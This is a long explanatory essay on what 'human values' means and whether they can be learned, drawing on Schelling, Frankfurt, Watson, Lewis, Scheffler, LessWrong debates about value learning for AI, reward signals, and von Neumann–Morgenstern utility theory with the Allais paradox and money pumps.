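# Do human values exist as something to be learned, and what does "values" mean?

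## The question and the distinctions it needs

People talk about one another's values as if claims about them could be right or wrong. A woman might say she has found out that she cares less about promotion than she thought, or a man's friends might say he never really wanted the big house. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, researchers who want machines to act on what people care about have asked whether such remarks report facts, and if so, what kind. This report uses "a person's values" as a placeholder for whatever in or about the person we refer to when we say what they value. Any tighter definition would take a side, since part of the dispute is whether the phrase refers to anything at all.

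Nadia, an invented smoker, says she wants to stop. On bad days she buys cigarettes, but sometimes she walks to the shop, finds it shut, and feels relieved. Her sister says that Nadia "really" wants to stop.

What fact, if any, would make the sister right? Suppose a friend says the opposite, that Nadia really wants to smoke and has picked up the habit of feeling guilty about it. The friend can agree with the sister about what Nadia says, buys and feels, but explain it differently. In the friend's view, Nadia says she wants to stop because smokers know what people expect them to say, and the shut door relieves her because it spares her the guilt. One of them may be wrong about some further fact about Nadia, or there may be no further fact and they are describing the same woman in two ways.

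Cases like hers are common, and the economist Thomas Schelling wrote extensively about them. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing that this is the last time, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes the structure more exactly. A person's preferences when she makes a decision differ from the ones she had beforehand. If she could have settled the matter earlier and ruled out any later change of mind, she would have chosen differently from the way she knows she will choose. The shut shop happens to impose a restriction that Nadia might have arranged for herself that morning.

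That is a good description, but it doesn't tell us whether the sister is right. In it, Nadia ranks things differently in the morning than in the evening. Most people side with her morning ranking, but siding with the earlier self is not always so natural. As a boy, Schelling admired the explorer Admiral Byrd and decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He made that decision while he was warm. When he woke up cold in the night, he cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but by bedtime he was warm again and left it off. It is unclear whether the warm boy or the cold boy knew what Schelling wanted.

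### What she values and what is worth valuing

Smoking is bad for Nadia, and this makes the sister's claim sound better supported than it may be. In a parallel case, Nadia says that she wants to stop visiting her difficult old father, but on bad days she goes anyway. Sometimes he isn't home, and she feels relieved. Her sister might well say that Nadia really wants to see him and finds it hard, not that she really wants to stop. Nadia's words, actions and feelings follow the same pattern in both cases. If the sister's verdict changes, something other than Nadia's psychology explains the change, most likely the sister's view that cigarettes are bad and visits to fathers are good.

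So we need to separate what Nadia values from what is worth valuing, which we can call goodness. People fail to value some things that are worth valuing, and they value some things that aren't. Settling one question also doesn't settle the other. There might be moral truths that Nadia doesn't care about, and she might still value her health even if there were no moral truths at all.

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) draws a similar line in a slightly different place. He suggests that people can look for their own values by noticing what they yearn for when they imagine it, though he allows that nobody knows what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all." By "Goodness" he means whatever people tell one another to value. This is a third thing to distinguish, and it is present in Nadia's case too. Her doctor and her sister tell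 her to value not smoking, and she reads the same message in the warning on the packet. The advice may be right, but being told to value something is different from its being worth valuing.

One commenter on the post challenged Wentworth with the case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals in a society that has taught him not to. On Wentworth's account, torturing animals seems to be one of the man's values. Many readers will recoil at this, but the distinction requires only that they can accept it as a description of the man and still hold that torturing animals is not worth valuing.

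In everyday talk, people don't distinguish what someone values from what she ought to value. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects to the phrase because it blurs what people prefer with what the speaker takes to be morally good. A reply to the post defends the vagueness, arguing that a noncommittal word is useful for something one does not yet understand. Both have a point. The word "values" can stay vague about what sort of thing values are, as long as it is clear whether it refers to what someone values or to what she ought to value.

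### What learning requires

Whether anyone can learn what Nadia values depends on what we mean by learning. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system learns, in the weak sense, when its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something when it holds a representation of that thing and corrects the representation in response to evidence. Nadia's body learns in the weak sense when it comes to expect nicotine at four o'clock. She seems to learn about herself if she says, after a month without cigarettes, "I thought smoking mattered to me, but I only wanted an excuse to leave the office."

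In her remark, Nadia describes a belief she held and says it was false. A belief can be false only if something other than the belief determines whether it is true. If whatever Nadia concluded about her values became her values the moment she concluded it, she could never be mistaken about them. She would be deciding her values, not learning them, because learning requires something that beliefs can be wrong about.

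Wentworth and Lorell point out that people often say things like "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", and they take this as evidence that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them. It is decent evidence that people have such beliefs, but weaker evidence that there are values for those beliefs to be about. As a footnote of theirs notes, a sufficiently confused person can have beliefs about where his dog is when he has no dog. He might even revise those beliefs after searching for it, so revising a belief doesn't establish that its object exists.

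The requirement applies to outsiders as much as to Nadia. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, complained that many proposals for learning human values assume a person has some true underlying reward and then offer a procedure for finding it. Turchin and Denkenberger quote his objection in *Literature Review*: "it's very hard to make something converge better onto something you haven't defined."

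### Four answers

What could the target be? There are four broad answers, and each gives the sister a different way of being right.

Nadia's values might be a structure in her mind. Wentworth and Lorell describe values this way and distinguish them from what a person says she prefers, what she chooses and how good she feels at any moment. On this view, those are all symptoms of that structure. The sister is right if the structure exists and ranks stopping above smoking. She could be wrong even if everything Nadia ever said and did supported her claim.

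Or they might be just a pattern in what Nadia does and feels, as an accent is a pattern in how someone speaks. There are still facts about who has a Scottish accent, and a listener can get them wrong. On this view, the sister is right if "she wants to stop" sums up Nadia's conduct and feelings better than the friend's summary does.

A more surprising suggestion is that values are a useful fiction. Someone who says that Harry Potter has no scar is wrong, even though Harry Potter doesn't exist. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that values are similar, in that people can form beliefs about them and learn more about them without those beliefs referring to any object in the world. The sister is then right in roughly the way that a careful reader is right about a character. Wentworth and Lorell also speak of a structure in the mind, which suggests that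 the answers may be more compatible than their labels imply.

Finally, there may be nothing definite for the sister to be right about until someone chooses a way of describing Nadia, including how much her words count against her purchases and whether the evening counts as much as the morning. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner raises the possibility that even the exact state of a person's brain allows different inferences about what the person wants. If so, people have no "True Values", his name for a single correct set of values hidden inside them. The sister would then be right under one way of describing Nadia, and the friend might be right under another. Each could still make mistakes by the standard of her own method, but neither could show that Nadia herself favours that method over its rival.

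### Who asks, and the terms they bring

Economists and decision theorists meet the question because their models start from what people want. A *preference*, in their sense, is a person's ranking of one option above another. We need the notion because preferences are the usual raw material for claims about values. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the person's preferences between gambles follow the expected number:

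expected utility = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome o, and u(o) is the number assigned to that outcome. Suppose that Nadia's numbers are 10 for a calm evening without a cigarette, 6 for an evening with one, and 0 for an evening of craving. If going without gives her an even chance of calm or craving, its expected utility is 5, so she smokes. If the chance of calm rises to seven in ten, the expected utility is 7, so she goes without. Much formal work treats a person's values as if they were a utility function, though real people's preferences often do not fit one. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a tradition going back to Milton Friedman in 1953 holds only that people behave "as if" they maximised utility. Many economists do not claim that people have such numbers in their heads.

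Nadia is a problem even for the modest version, because a single utility function needs a single ranking and she appears to have two. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), Schelling wrote that such a smoker behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The first may be in command most of the time, but the second needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. Thaler, in a working paper on self-control, went further and modelled the individual as an organisation, to apply what economists already knew about conflicts of interest within firms. Both models describe conduct and explain well why a person might pay to have options taken away, but neither requires deciding which of the two people is the real Nadia.

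The question is more practical for AI researchers. *Value learning*, the project of having a machine infer what people value from evidence about them, has done most to make people ask whether there is anything to infer. Turchin and Denkenberger surveyed what 22 authors on AI safety had written about the nature of human values up to the start of 2019. They sorted the theories partly by where they placed values. "Internalist" theories held that values are hidden in the brain, and "behaviorist" theories held that values appear only in behaviour, such as choice or approval. The theories contradicted one another, several had good support, and some authors had proposed more than one. The disagreement has lasted. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post from December 2025, argues that good work on alignment seems to require a correct understanding of what values are,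 and that a competent researcher today should therefore be confused or uncertain about it.

Value learning often uses a *reward function*, which a modeller assigns to an agent and assumes the agent pursues. In an example from *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024), the function for a program that plays noughts and crosses might give one point for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Many proposals treat finding out what Nadia values as finding the right reward function for her, though nobody wrote hers down the way a programmer wrote down the one for noughts and crosses.

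A *reward signal* is something else: a physical signal in the brain that reinforces behaviour. A standard model of how it works goes as follows. A mouse hears a sound, s, and then gets cheese, s′. Write V for the value that its brain attaches to each, meaning the reward it expects from there on, and r for the signal that the cheese sets off. The brain computes the gap between what it expected and what it got,

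δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

and adds δ to V(s). If both values start at zero and r is 1, then δ is 1, and V(s) rises from 0 to 1. From now on the sound alone is good news.

We need to distinguish the signal from the function because cigarettes are very good at setting off the signal, and anyone who confuses the two will conclude that Nadia values smoking. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) presents the difficulty as a puzzle in *Evidentialism about Reward*: we want reward to be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, but we also want it to be what the agent is trying to achieve. If the signal were the aim, the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggered it. If reward were instead the achievement of sophisticated goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, we would need some other account of how they acquire those goals. He proposes that the signal is only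 evidence about what the mind aims at.

Philosophers of mind care about this because values are supposed to help explain action. Aronowitz asks the sister's question, what someone really values, about a woman named Masha. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist, and now disavows the rules she was raised on. Her speech, her feelings and most of her choices are secular, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz says Masha values a secular life and also aspects of the religious one, because part of what a person values lies in how she divides up her options before she weighs them. A woman who asks "meat or dairy?" will sometimes choose a different meal from one who asks "spicy or not?" If this is right, a Nadia who had quit smoking and was glad of it might still value something about cigarettes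 as long as she kept dividing her day into the stretches between breaks.

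## What people mean by "values" before any definition

When Nadia's sister tells friends that Nadia really values her health, they understand her without needing a definition of "values", and some of them disagree. Philosophers call such a concept *pre-formal*, meaning that people use it competently before anyone has defined it exactly. "Heavy" and "late" were once pre-formal too. A theory of values would replace the sister's rough concept with an exact one, and she can fairly ask whether she could still use it for the same purposes.

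### From warmth to temperature

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication*. The theorist starts from a rough concept, uses examples to clarify which of its uses she means, and then replaces it with an exact one. Carnap judged the new concept by four standards. It should be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, though he allowed considerable differences. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws with it. And it should be as simple as the other standards permit.

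Warmth was one of his examples. Before thermometers, people could sort things into warm and cold, and could usually tell which of two things was warmer. A thermometer turns that ranking into numbers. The numbers mostly match what people feel, and where they differ, we trust the thermometer. On a winter morning, an iron railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although both are at the same temperature, because iron draws heat out of the hand faster. People accept the thermometer's correction in large part because physics can explain their mistake. A theory that implied Nadia was wrong about her own values would likewise need to explain how she had gone wrong.

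In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. The word "warmth" had covered two quantities, heat and temperature, and nobody could have found out which one it "really" meant by thinking harder about the word. "Values" could also turn out to cover more than one thing. Or it could be like "choleric", which doctors applied competently to bad-tempered patients for centuries, although an excess of yellow bile wasn't causing their bad temper.

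*Human Values ≠ Goodness* begins with a warning that seems to conflict with all this. Wentworth writes that nobody gets to choose the definition of a word in common use, and that people who announce their own definition nearly always slip back into the ordinary meaning without noticing, and so mislead themselves. To catch this, he suggests replacing the word with an invented one wherever they use it, such as "Bixness" for "Goodness". Carnap could answer that an explication doesn't report common usage, so it can't be false the way a dictionary entry can, but can only serve its purpose well or badly. Wentworth's test is still useful to the people Carnap was advising. An economist who defines Nadia's values as her choices should be able to replace "values" with "choices" everywhere in his writing. If one of his sentences then says that Nadia chose against her choices, he was still using the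 ordinary meaning of "values" there.

### What ordinary use requires

People who talk about someone's values seem to assume at least five things: that her values guide what she does, can conflict, can change, and differ from passing urges, and that she can be wrong about them. The only evidence for this list is that certain remarks sound odd, but that is the right kind of evidence for how people ordinarily use the word.

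If Nadia said she valued her health but had never refused a cigarette, made a plan to stop or minded failing, her sister would stop believing her. But her sister doesn't expect her to resist every time. It is enough that Nadia has thrown away half-full packets and taken the long way home to avoid the shop. Nadia's cravings guide her actions too, and she has also walked to the shop in the rain to buy cigarettes. So we can't tell just from the fact that a desire guides her actions whether her sister is right, or the friend who thinks Nadia really wants to smoke.

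Nadia also values the ten minutes she spends on the office steps each afternoon with two colleagues who smoke. She finds it very hard to join them without smoking, but she isn't wrong to value both their company and her health. By contrast, if she believes both that the shop is open and that it is shut, she has to give up one of those beliefs. When she chooses the company over her health, she still cares about her health, and she regrets the choice on the way back to her desk. If a theory reduces her values to a single ranking, it needs some other explanation for her regret.

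It is hard to tell whether someone was wrong about their values or their values changed. After a month without cigarettes, Nadia said that she had only ever wanted an excuse to leave the office, which fits either explanation. A commenter under *Don't use the phrase "human values"* gives the example of a man who sets out for a shop because he thinks it has the food he wants, and then learns that it is closed. An onlooker sees him stop wanting to go to the shop, but he still wants the same food and has only learned something about the shop. The commenter suspects that much of what looks like change in people's values is like this, even for grand values such as autonomy. That is surely true in some cases, but a woman who says that having a child changed what she cares about doesn't usually mean that she was wrong about her values throughout her twenties. Ordinary speakers allow for both error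 and change.

Urges also differ from values. If a doctor offered Nadia a pill that would permanently remove her four o'clock craving, she would take it, but she would refuse one that would remove her concern for her health. Her attitude to losing each motive separates the two cases better than the motive's strength or duration does. Her craving is strong, and although it lasts only a few minutes, some cravings last for decades. Several philosophers have built accounts of valuing on a similar idea.

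### The neighbouring words

Theorists often replace "values" with a more familiar word, but each substitute loses something. "Desire" is too broad, because it covers anything that moves Nadia, including her craving for a cigarette. She can complete a goal, such as going thirty days without a cigarette, but she will still value her health afterward. Moral principles apply to other people as well, and values need not. Nadia thinks everyone should keep promises, but she doesn't think everyone should swim in the sea, which she loves. Feelings come and go, but Nadia values her sister even while asleep or furious with her.

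"Preference" is the most popular substitute and the most technical. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* warns that a ranking of options is a measure of what we care about, not the thing itself. Suppose Nadia and a colleague both rank quitting above smoking, she because of her lungs and he because of the price. They have the same preference but seem to value different things. A defender of preferences can rightly answer that a longer list of preferences would tell them apart, because they would rank the options differently if cigarettes were free. But the longer list would only show where their rankings differ, and would leave out that she cares about illness and he cares about money.

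*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this complaint more generally, arguing that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and judges a thing, as "cruel" and "loyal" do. If Nadia values loyalty, she looks for it in a friend, but a ranking of her friends wouldn't show that.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* annotates 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and finds that most of them never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some of the apparent agreement in this field is merely verbal. Many technical proposals presuppose that AI systems should follow human preferences, but "human preferences" and "human values" can each mean different things, and writers often leave their meaning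 to intuition.

### Philosophical accounts of valuing

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt wanted to explain what separates persons from other creatures that want things, rather than to define values. He answered that persons also have desires about their desires. Nadia wants a cigarette, which is a first-order desire. She also wants not to want one, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than himself made him do it. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but no view about which should win.

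This gives the sister an attractive argument. Nadia really wants to stop because that is the desire she wants to win.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why a second-order desire should settle anything, since it is just one more desire. If Nadia can disown her craving, she can also disown a desire about her craving. At fifteen she wanted to want cigarettes, and she now finds that embarrassing. A third-order desire is open to the same doubt. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop at any one level.

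Watson looked instead to what a person judges worth doing. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sets no value at all on drowning her child, not even a small one that her love outweighs. So a person can have a strong desire and give it no weight when she judges what is worth doing. If Watson is right, the sister should pay little attention to the strength of Nadia's craving and ask what Nadia thinks is worth doing, all things considered. On most days Nadia thinks that stopping is worth it and smoking isn't.

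Watson's account seems right about the bath and the squash court, but it makes valuing too much like holding an opinion. In *Valuing ice cream sandwiches*, Peta judges ice cream sandwiches to be good, but she is eating one because her friends bet that she would. Without the bet she would rarely, if ever, get one. Peter, who is eating one alone nearby, judges them good for all the same reasons, yet it is hard to believe that the two value ice cream sandwiches equally. People can also embrace something without judging it best. Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that someone can throw herself wholeheartedly into such a course, perhaps because it is thrilling.

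David Lewis returned to desires about desires in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), where he asked what kind of mental state valuing is. He ruled out feelings because people have such varied feelings when they value things. He ruled out plain desire because an addict can desire his high and hate himself for desiring it. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account, Nadia could value a calm evening without a cigarette even when the prospect bored her, as long as she wanted to want it. Lewis made the further claim that something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions of reflection.

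Frankfurt had already described a case that poses a problem for Lewis's view. A doctor who treats addicts would like to feel their craving in order to understand it. He desires to desire the drug but has no wish to take it, and it would be strange to say that he values it. Frankfurt can explain this case because the doctor doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. Lewis needs a different reply, and the obvious one is to count only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. Even so, people value many things without thinking about their own desires. Nadia values her sister but may never have formed a desire to want her company.

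By 2010, the search for a single ingredient looked unpromising, and Samuel Scheffler gave it up in his essay *Valuing*. On his account, valuing something means believing that it is valuable, being prone to a range of emotions about it, regarding those emotions as fitting, and treating certain facts about it as reasons for acting. The belief alone isn't enough, because people can think a pursuit is worthwhile without caring about it. Nadia, for example, thinks birdwatching is a fine way to spend a life, but she wouldn't mind if she never saw another heron. She does value her health. A bad cough frightens her, she thinks her fear is fitting, and she takes the cough as a reason to see a doctor.

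Scheffler's account probably fits ordinary use best, but it has drawbacks. A four-year-old can be heartbroken over a lost toy rabbit without any belief about whether toy rabbits are valuable. Scheffler could call that caring and keep the word "valuing" for something more grown-up, though parents may see no need for the distinction. It is also unclear how the account applies to someone who meets only some of its conditions. In a bad month, Nadia still believes that her health matters but feels nothing when she looks at the warning on the packet, so she has some of the ingredients of valuing her health and lacks others. That may well describe Nadia accurately, but Carnap would have considered the account less exact because it leaves her case unsettled.

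### The pull felt in imagination

In November 2025, much the same argument broke out again on the forum LessWrong, mostly among people who came from AI research, when Wentworth published the post about values and goodness. His test is to notice what one yearns for when imagining it, which is simpler than any of the philosophers' accounts. He calls the feeling "yumminess", and it includes a sense that one would be more complete with the thing. His examples include a great night of dancing, sitting alone on his balcony to watch the city, and a mathematical framework for understanding the internal structure of minds. In a footnote, he adds that the framework first gives him a mild "ugh", because he has tried to build one and failed. He feels the yearning only when he sets that aside and pictures the finished product. So even Wentworth has to interpret his feelings to some extent, and he needs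 something other than the feelings to decide which of them count.

Goodness, in Wentworth's sense, is something people learn from others. Parents, teachers and books told him not to steal, to share, to tidy up and not to pick his nose. Some of these rules help strangers trust one another, and others mainly make children easier to manage. He calls the whole collection a "memetic egregore", roughly a body of ideas that persists because people keep passing it on. When it clashes with what someone yearns for, the yearning usually survives and the person is left in inner conflict, like a gay man in a society that condemns him. Wentworth does not advise discarding all the rules. His invented character Albert does that and ends up broke, friendless or in prison.

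Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience-minded AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth was describing what most people call desires. He also thought the post left out norms that people have fully taken in. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old girl who arranges her pillows in a way she has never mentioned to anyone, rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, and adores crop tops with giant sweatpants because the older girls and celebrities she admires wear them. The pillows are her own desire, and kindness is a norm she hasn't taken in. The clothes are a norm she has taken in completely, and she would be insulted if you told her she was only copying. Wentworth's post contrasts what people want with what others tell them to want, and the clothes don't clearly fit on either side.

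Wentworth replied that the clothes do belong to the girl's values insofar as the style itself makes her yearn for it. Insofar as she feels social anxiety or longs to be liked, the style is not part of her values, although being liked may be. It doesn't matter to him that other people instilled the feeling. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the contrast in his title. Another commenter complained that the post sorts one group of values by how they feel and the other by where they came from, which is like dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix. Wentworth more or less grants this complaint when he counts yearnings that came from other people as values.

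A different commenter pressed the point about feelings. He holds "help sick friends" as a considered value, but when he thinks about buying groceries for a sick friend and leaving them on the doorstep, he feels no pull and mostly finds the idea annoying. He thinks that "What do you value?" and "What are your values?" are different questions, the first about what someone finds desirable and the second about something closer to ethical principles. One possible defence of Wentworth is that the shopping is only a means, and the man might well feel the pull if he pictured his friend fed and recovering. Other cases in the thread are harder to explain this way. One person says that a new relationship feels far yummier than the same relationship ten years on, although the later one is worth much more to her. Another says that having a room to sleep in is among the things he cares about most and feels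 least about. People seem to yearn for what they lack, but they can also value what they already have.

In this thread, Wei Dai, who has long written about unsolved philosophical problems in AI safety, asked Wentworth about the sadist from the previous section. Should a man who loves torturing animals follow society's rules only as far as they let him torture more animals in the long run? Wentworth said that the man would have practical reasons to hold back, since other people hate the torture and he presumably wants friends. He added that in a world where nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, those people should, by their own values, torture lots of them. He thought this was controversial mostly for stupid reasons, because people want their own values to be the one true good.

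The reply is consistent as a description of what would satisfy those people, but Dai's worry was about confidence. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which he wrote partly in response to this thread, compares homemade theories of what values and morality are to homemade encryption. Anyone may invent a new cipher, but no sensible person relies on it for something important before experts have tried hard to break it.

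The strongest objection is that Wentworth's test treats a heroin addict and a gay man alike if both live among people who condemn what they yearn for, because each man feels a strong pull that meets social disapproval. Yet most people would now say that the addict is right to want to be rid of his yearning and that the gay man would be wrong to want this. The commenter who raised the objection thinks the difference lies in what each man wants to want. The addict really does want to be rid of his yearning, whereas the ashamed gay man mistakenly believes he wants to be rid of his.

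This is Frankfurt's distinction with an important addition. Frankfurt and Lewis would have trouble with these two men as well. If the gay man sincerely wants not to want men, then by Lewis's definition he doesn't value his relationships with them, which seems false. The commenter avoids this by saying that people can be wrong about their second-order desires too. But then there must be some fact about what the man wants to want, apart from what he says and believes about it, so the sister's original difficulty recurs for second-order desires. The verdict on the two men may instead come from the view that heroin ruins lives and love between men doesn't. The commenter anticipated this suspicion and said that his distinction would hold equally for a sexual taste he disapproved of.

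### Whether to keep the word

People agree so little about what values are that one might stop using the word, as *Don't use the phrase "human values"* advises. The phrase blurs preference and goodness, and it doesn't specify whose values are meant. They could be those of the speaker, most people, certain people, or people as they would be after long reflection. The phrase also carries assumptions that few of its users defend, such as that everyone would come to value the same things given enough time and information. The post recommends saying "moral goodness" when that is the subject, and otherwise saying "preferences" and specifying whose.

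Wentworth replied that he is vague on purpose, for two reasons. First, when he names a particular goal for an AI system, newcomers want to argue about whether it should be love or the Bible instead, and nobody discusses how to make a system aim at anything at all. He compares them to a committee that is planning a nuclear power plant but spends its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone has views about paint. Second, apart from AI, he wants to talk about how people's values work in general, and every exact word available means something else. "Preferences", for example, has an established mathematical sense that he doesn't intend. He therefore uses "values" as a placeholder until he understands the thing better.

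Nina Panickssery granted that this made sense as a strategy but thought it bad for discussion, because readers can't be expected to guess that a writer is being vague on purpose. She suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal". Wentworth agreed that such terms are often better when the subject is AI, but they don't work for talking about Nadia, who has no developer. Another participant doubted that the recommended words are any clearer. Someone's "preferences" might mean what they want now or what they would want after long thought, and a writer has to specify which, as with "values".

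The history of temperature gives Wentworth some support. Fahrenheit was making good thermometers decades before Black distinguished heat from temperature, so people can make progress on a quantity before they can define it. But Fahrenheit's customers usually agreed already about which of two things was warmer, whereas Nadia's sister and her friend know the same facts about Nadia and can't agree on whether she values smoking.

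## What utility theory requires and how people depart from it

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use a person's choices between gambles to assign a number to each outcome she might end up with. The method works only for people whose preferences meet four conditions. If Nadia's did, her sister and her friend could perhaps stop arguing and look up which outcome had the higher number, though the numbers measure less than they seem to.

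### The axioms and the theorem

In this theory, a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a gamble with only one outcome. We write A ≻ B when a person prefers A to B, A ~ B when she is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B when one or the other is true. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

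- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some probability p.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Completeness requires a person to have a view on any two options, even if that view is indifference. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* explains continuity as the requirement that, when one gamble ranks between two others, some probability mix of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. Many people accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to save a pound on milk. Continuity can still sound too strong when the worst outcome is terrible, because few people think they would risk their lives for a pound.

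Independence is less obvious. Suppose Nadia prefers tea to coffee, and the office drinks machine takes her money and gives her nothing one time in ten. Independence requires her to press the button for tea, since the risk is the same for either drink.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least as high as that of B. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit of measurement. If u represents the preferences in this way, so does a·u + b for any number b and any positive a, and no other function does.

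### Reading off a number

In the first section, Nadia had a utility of 10 for a calm evening without a cigarette, 6 for an evening with one, and 0 for an evening of craving. If her preferences meet the axioms, an economist could get those numbers by asking her a few questions.

She ranks calm above the cigarette and the cigarette above craving. The economist can choose any two numbers for the top and bottom, so he picks 10 and 0. He then offers her a choice between a cigarette for certain and an evening without one that will be calm with probability p and full of craving otherwise. When p is 0.9 she goes without, and when it is 0.3 she smokes. Somewhere in between she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at 0.6, then

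u(cigarette) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If he had started with 100 for the calm evening and 20 for the craving, he would have got 68 for the cigarette, and every prediction about her choices would have been the same. Only the ratios between gaps stay the same when the scale changes. The gap from cigarette to calm is two-thirds of the gap from craving to cigarette on both scales. So it makes no sense to say that a calm evening is ten-sixths as good as a cigarette, just as 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C.

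Even the gaps are hard to interpret. A woman who enjoyed cigarettes no more than Nadia does, but hated taking chances, might refuse the gamble until p reached 0.8, and the economist would then write down 8. His number mixes how much she likes the cigarette with how she feels about risk, and he can't use the theorem to separate the two.

The theorem establishes that a utility function can *represent* preferences that meet the axioms, but the function need not exist as a part of the person. The economist gave a calm evening a higher number because Nadia chose it, so the number doesn't explain her choice. A machine that looked up every choice in a long table would also have a utility function, as long as the choices in the table met the axioms, but nobody would find the function by opening the machine.

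*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, describes a common reversal of this, in which people treat the utility function as the source of the preferences. They identify utility with some quantity in the person, such as a biological signal, the energy she spends, or units of pleasure. Such a quantity may well exist, but evidence for it has to come from outside the theorem.

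Nor would the numbers settle the argument about Nadia, since her friend could accept the ranking and still put it down to guilt.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Allais published a pair of choices between gambles that many sensible people answer in a way no utility function can match. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people in Israel to imagine choosing between gambles for Israeli pounds, when a typical family there took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

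We can picture each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will win. The table gives the prize in each case.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Eighty-two percent of participants chose B, the sure thing, over A, and 83 percent chose C over D. Sixty-one percent chose both B and C.

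Suppose that one of those people had a utility function. Since she prefers B to A,

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0).

She also prefers C to D, so

0.33u(2,500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.34u(2,400).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we put in, however cautious she is and however much she cares about money. Her choices violate independence, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble she takes.

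The effect also occurs when the prizes aren't money. In the same paper, 78 percent preferred a one-week tour of England for certain to an even chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances fell to 10 percent for the short tour and 5 percent for the long one, 67 percent preferred the long one. People seem to care much more about the difference between certain and nearly certain than about the same difference between two small chances.

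Both of those experiments used imaginary prizes. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) wrote that experiments with real payoffs had confirmed such findings. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, compiled 81 experiments and found that the effect was most likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical. So we can be confident that many people break independence in some choices, but we can't infer from the 1979 percentages how often they do so when they shop or choose a pension.

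### Cycles and the money pump

Transitivity fails when someone's preferences go round in a circle. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

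Suppose Maurice prefers Rome to the Alps, staying at home to Rome, and the Alps to staying at home, and will pay £10 to get something he prefers. He starts with a ticket to the Alps. A travel agent charges him £10 to swap it for a ticket to Rome, £10 to give that up and stay at home, and £10 for a ticket to the Alps. He now has the ticket he started with and £30 less, and the agent can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is supposed to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, since they lead Maurice to pay for nothing.

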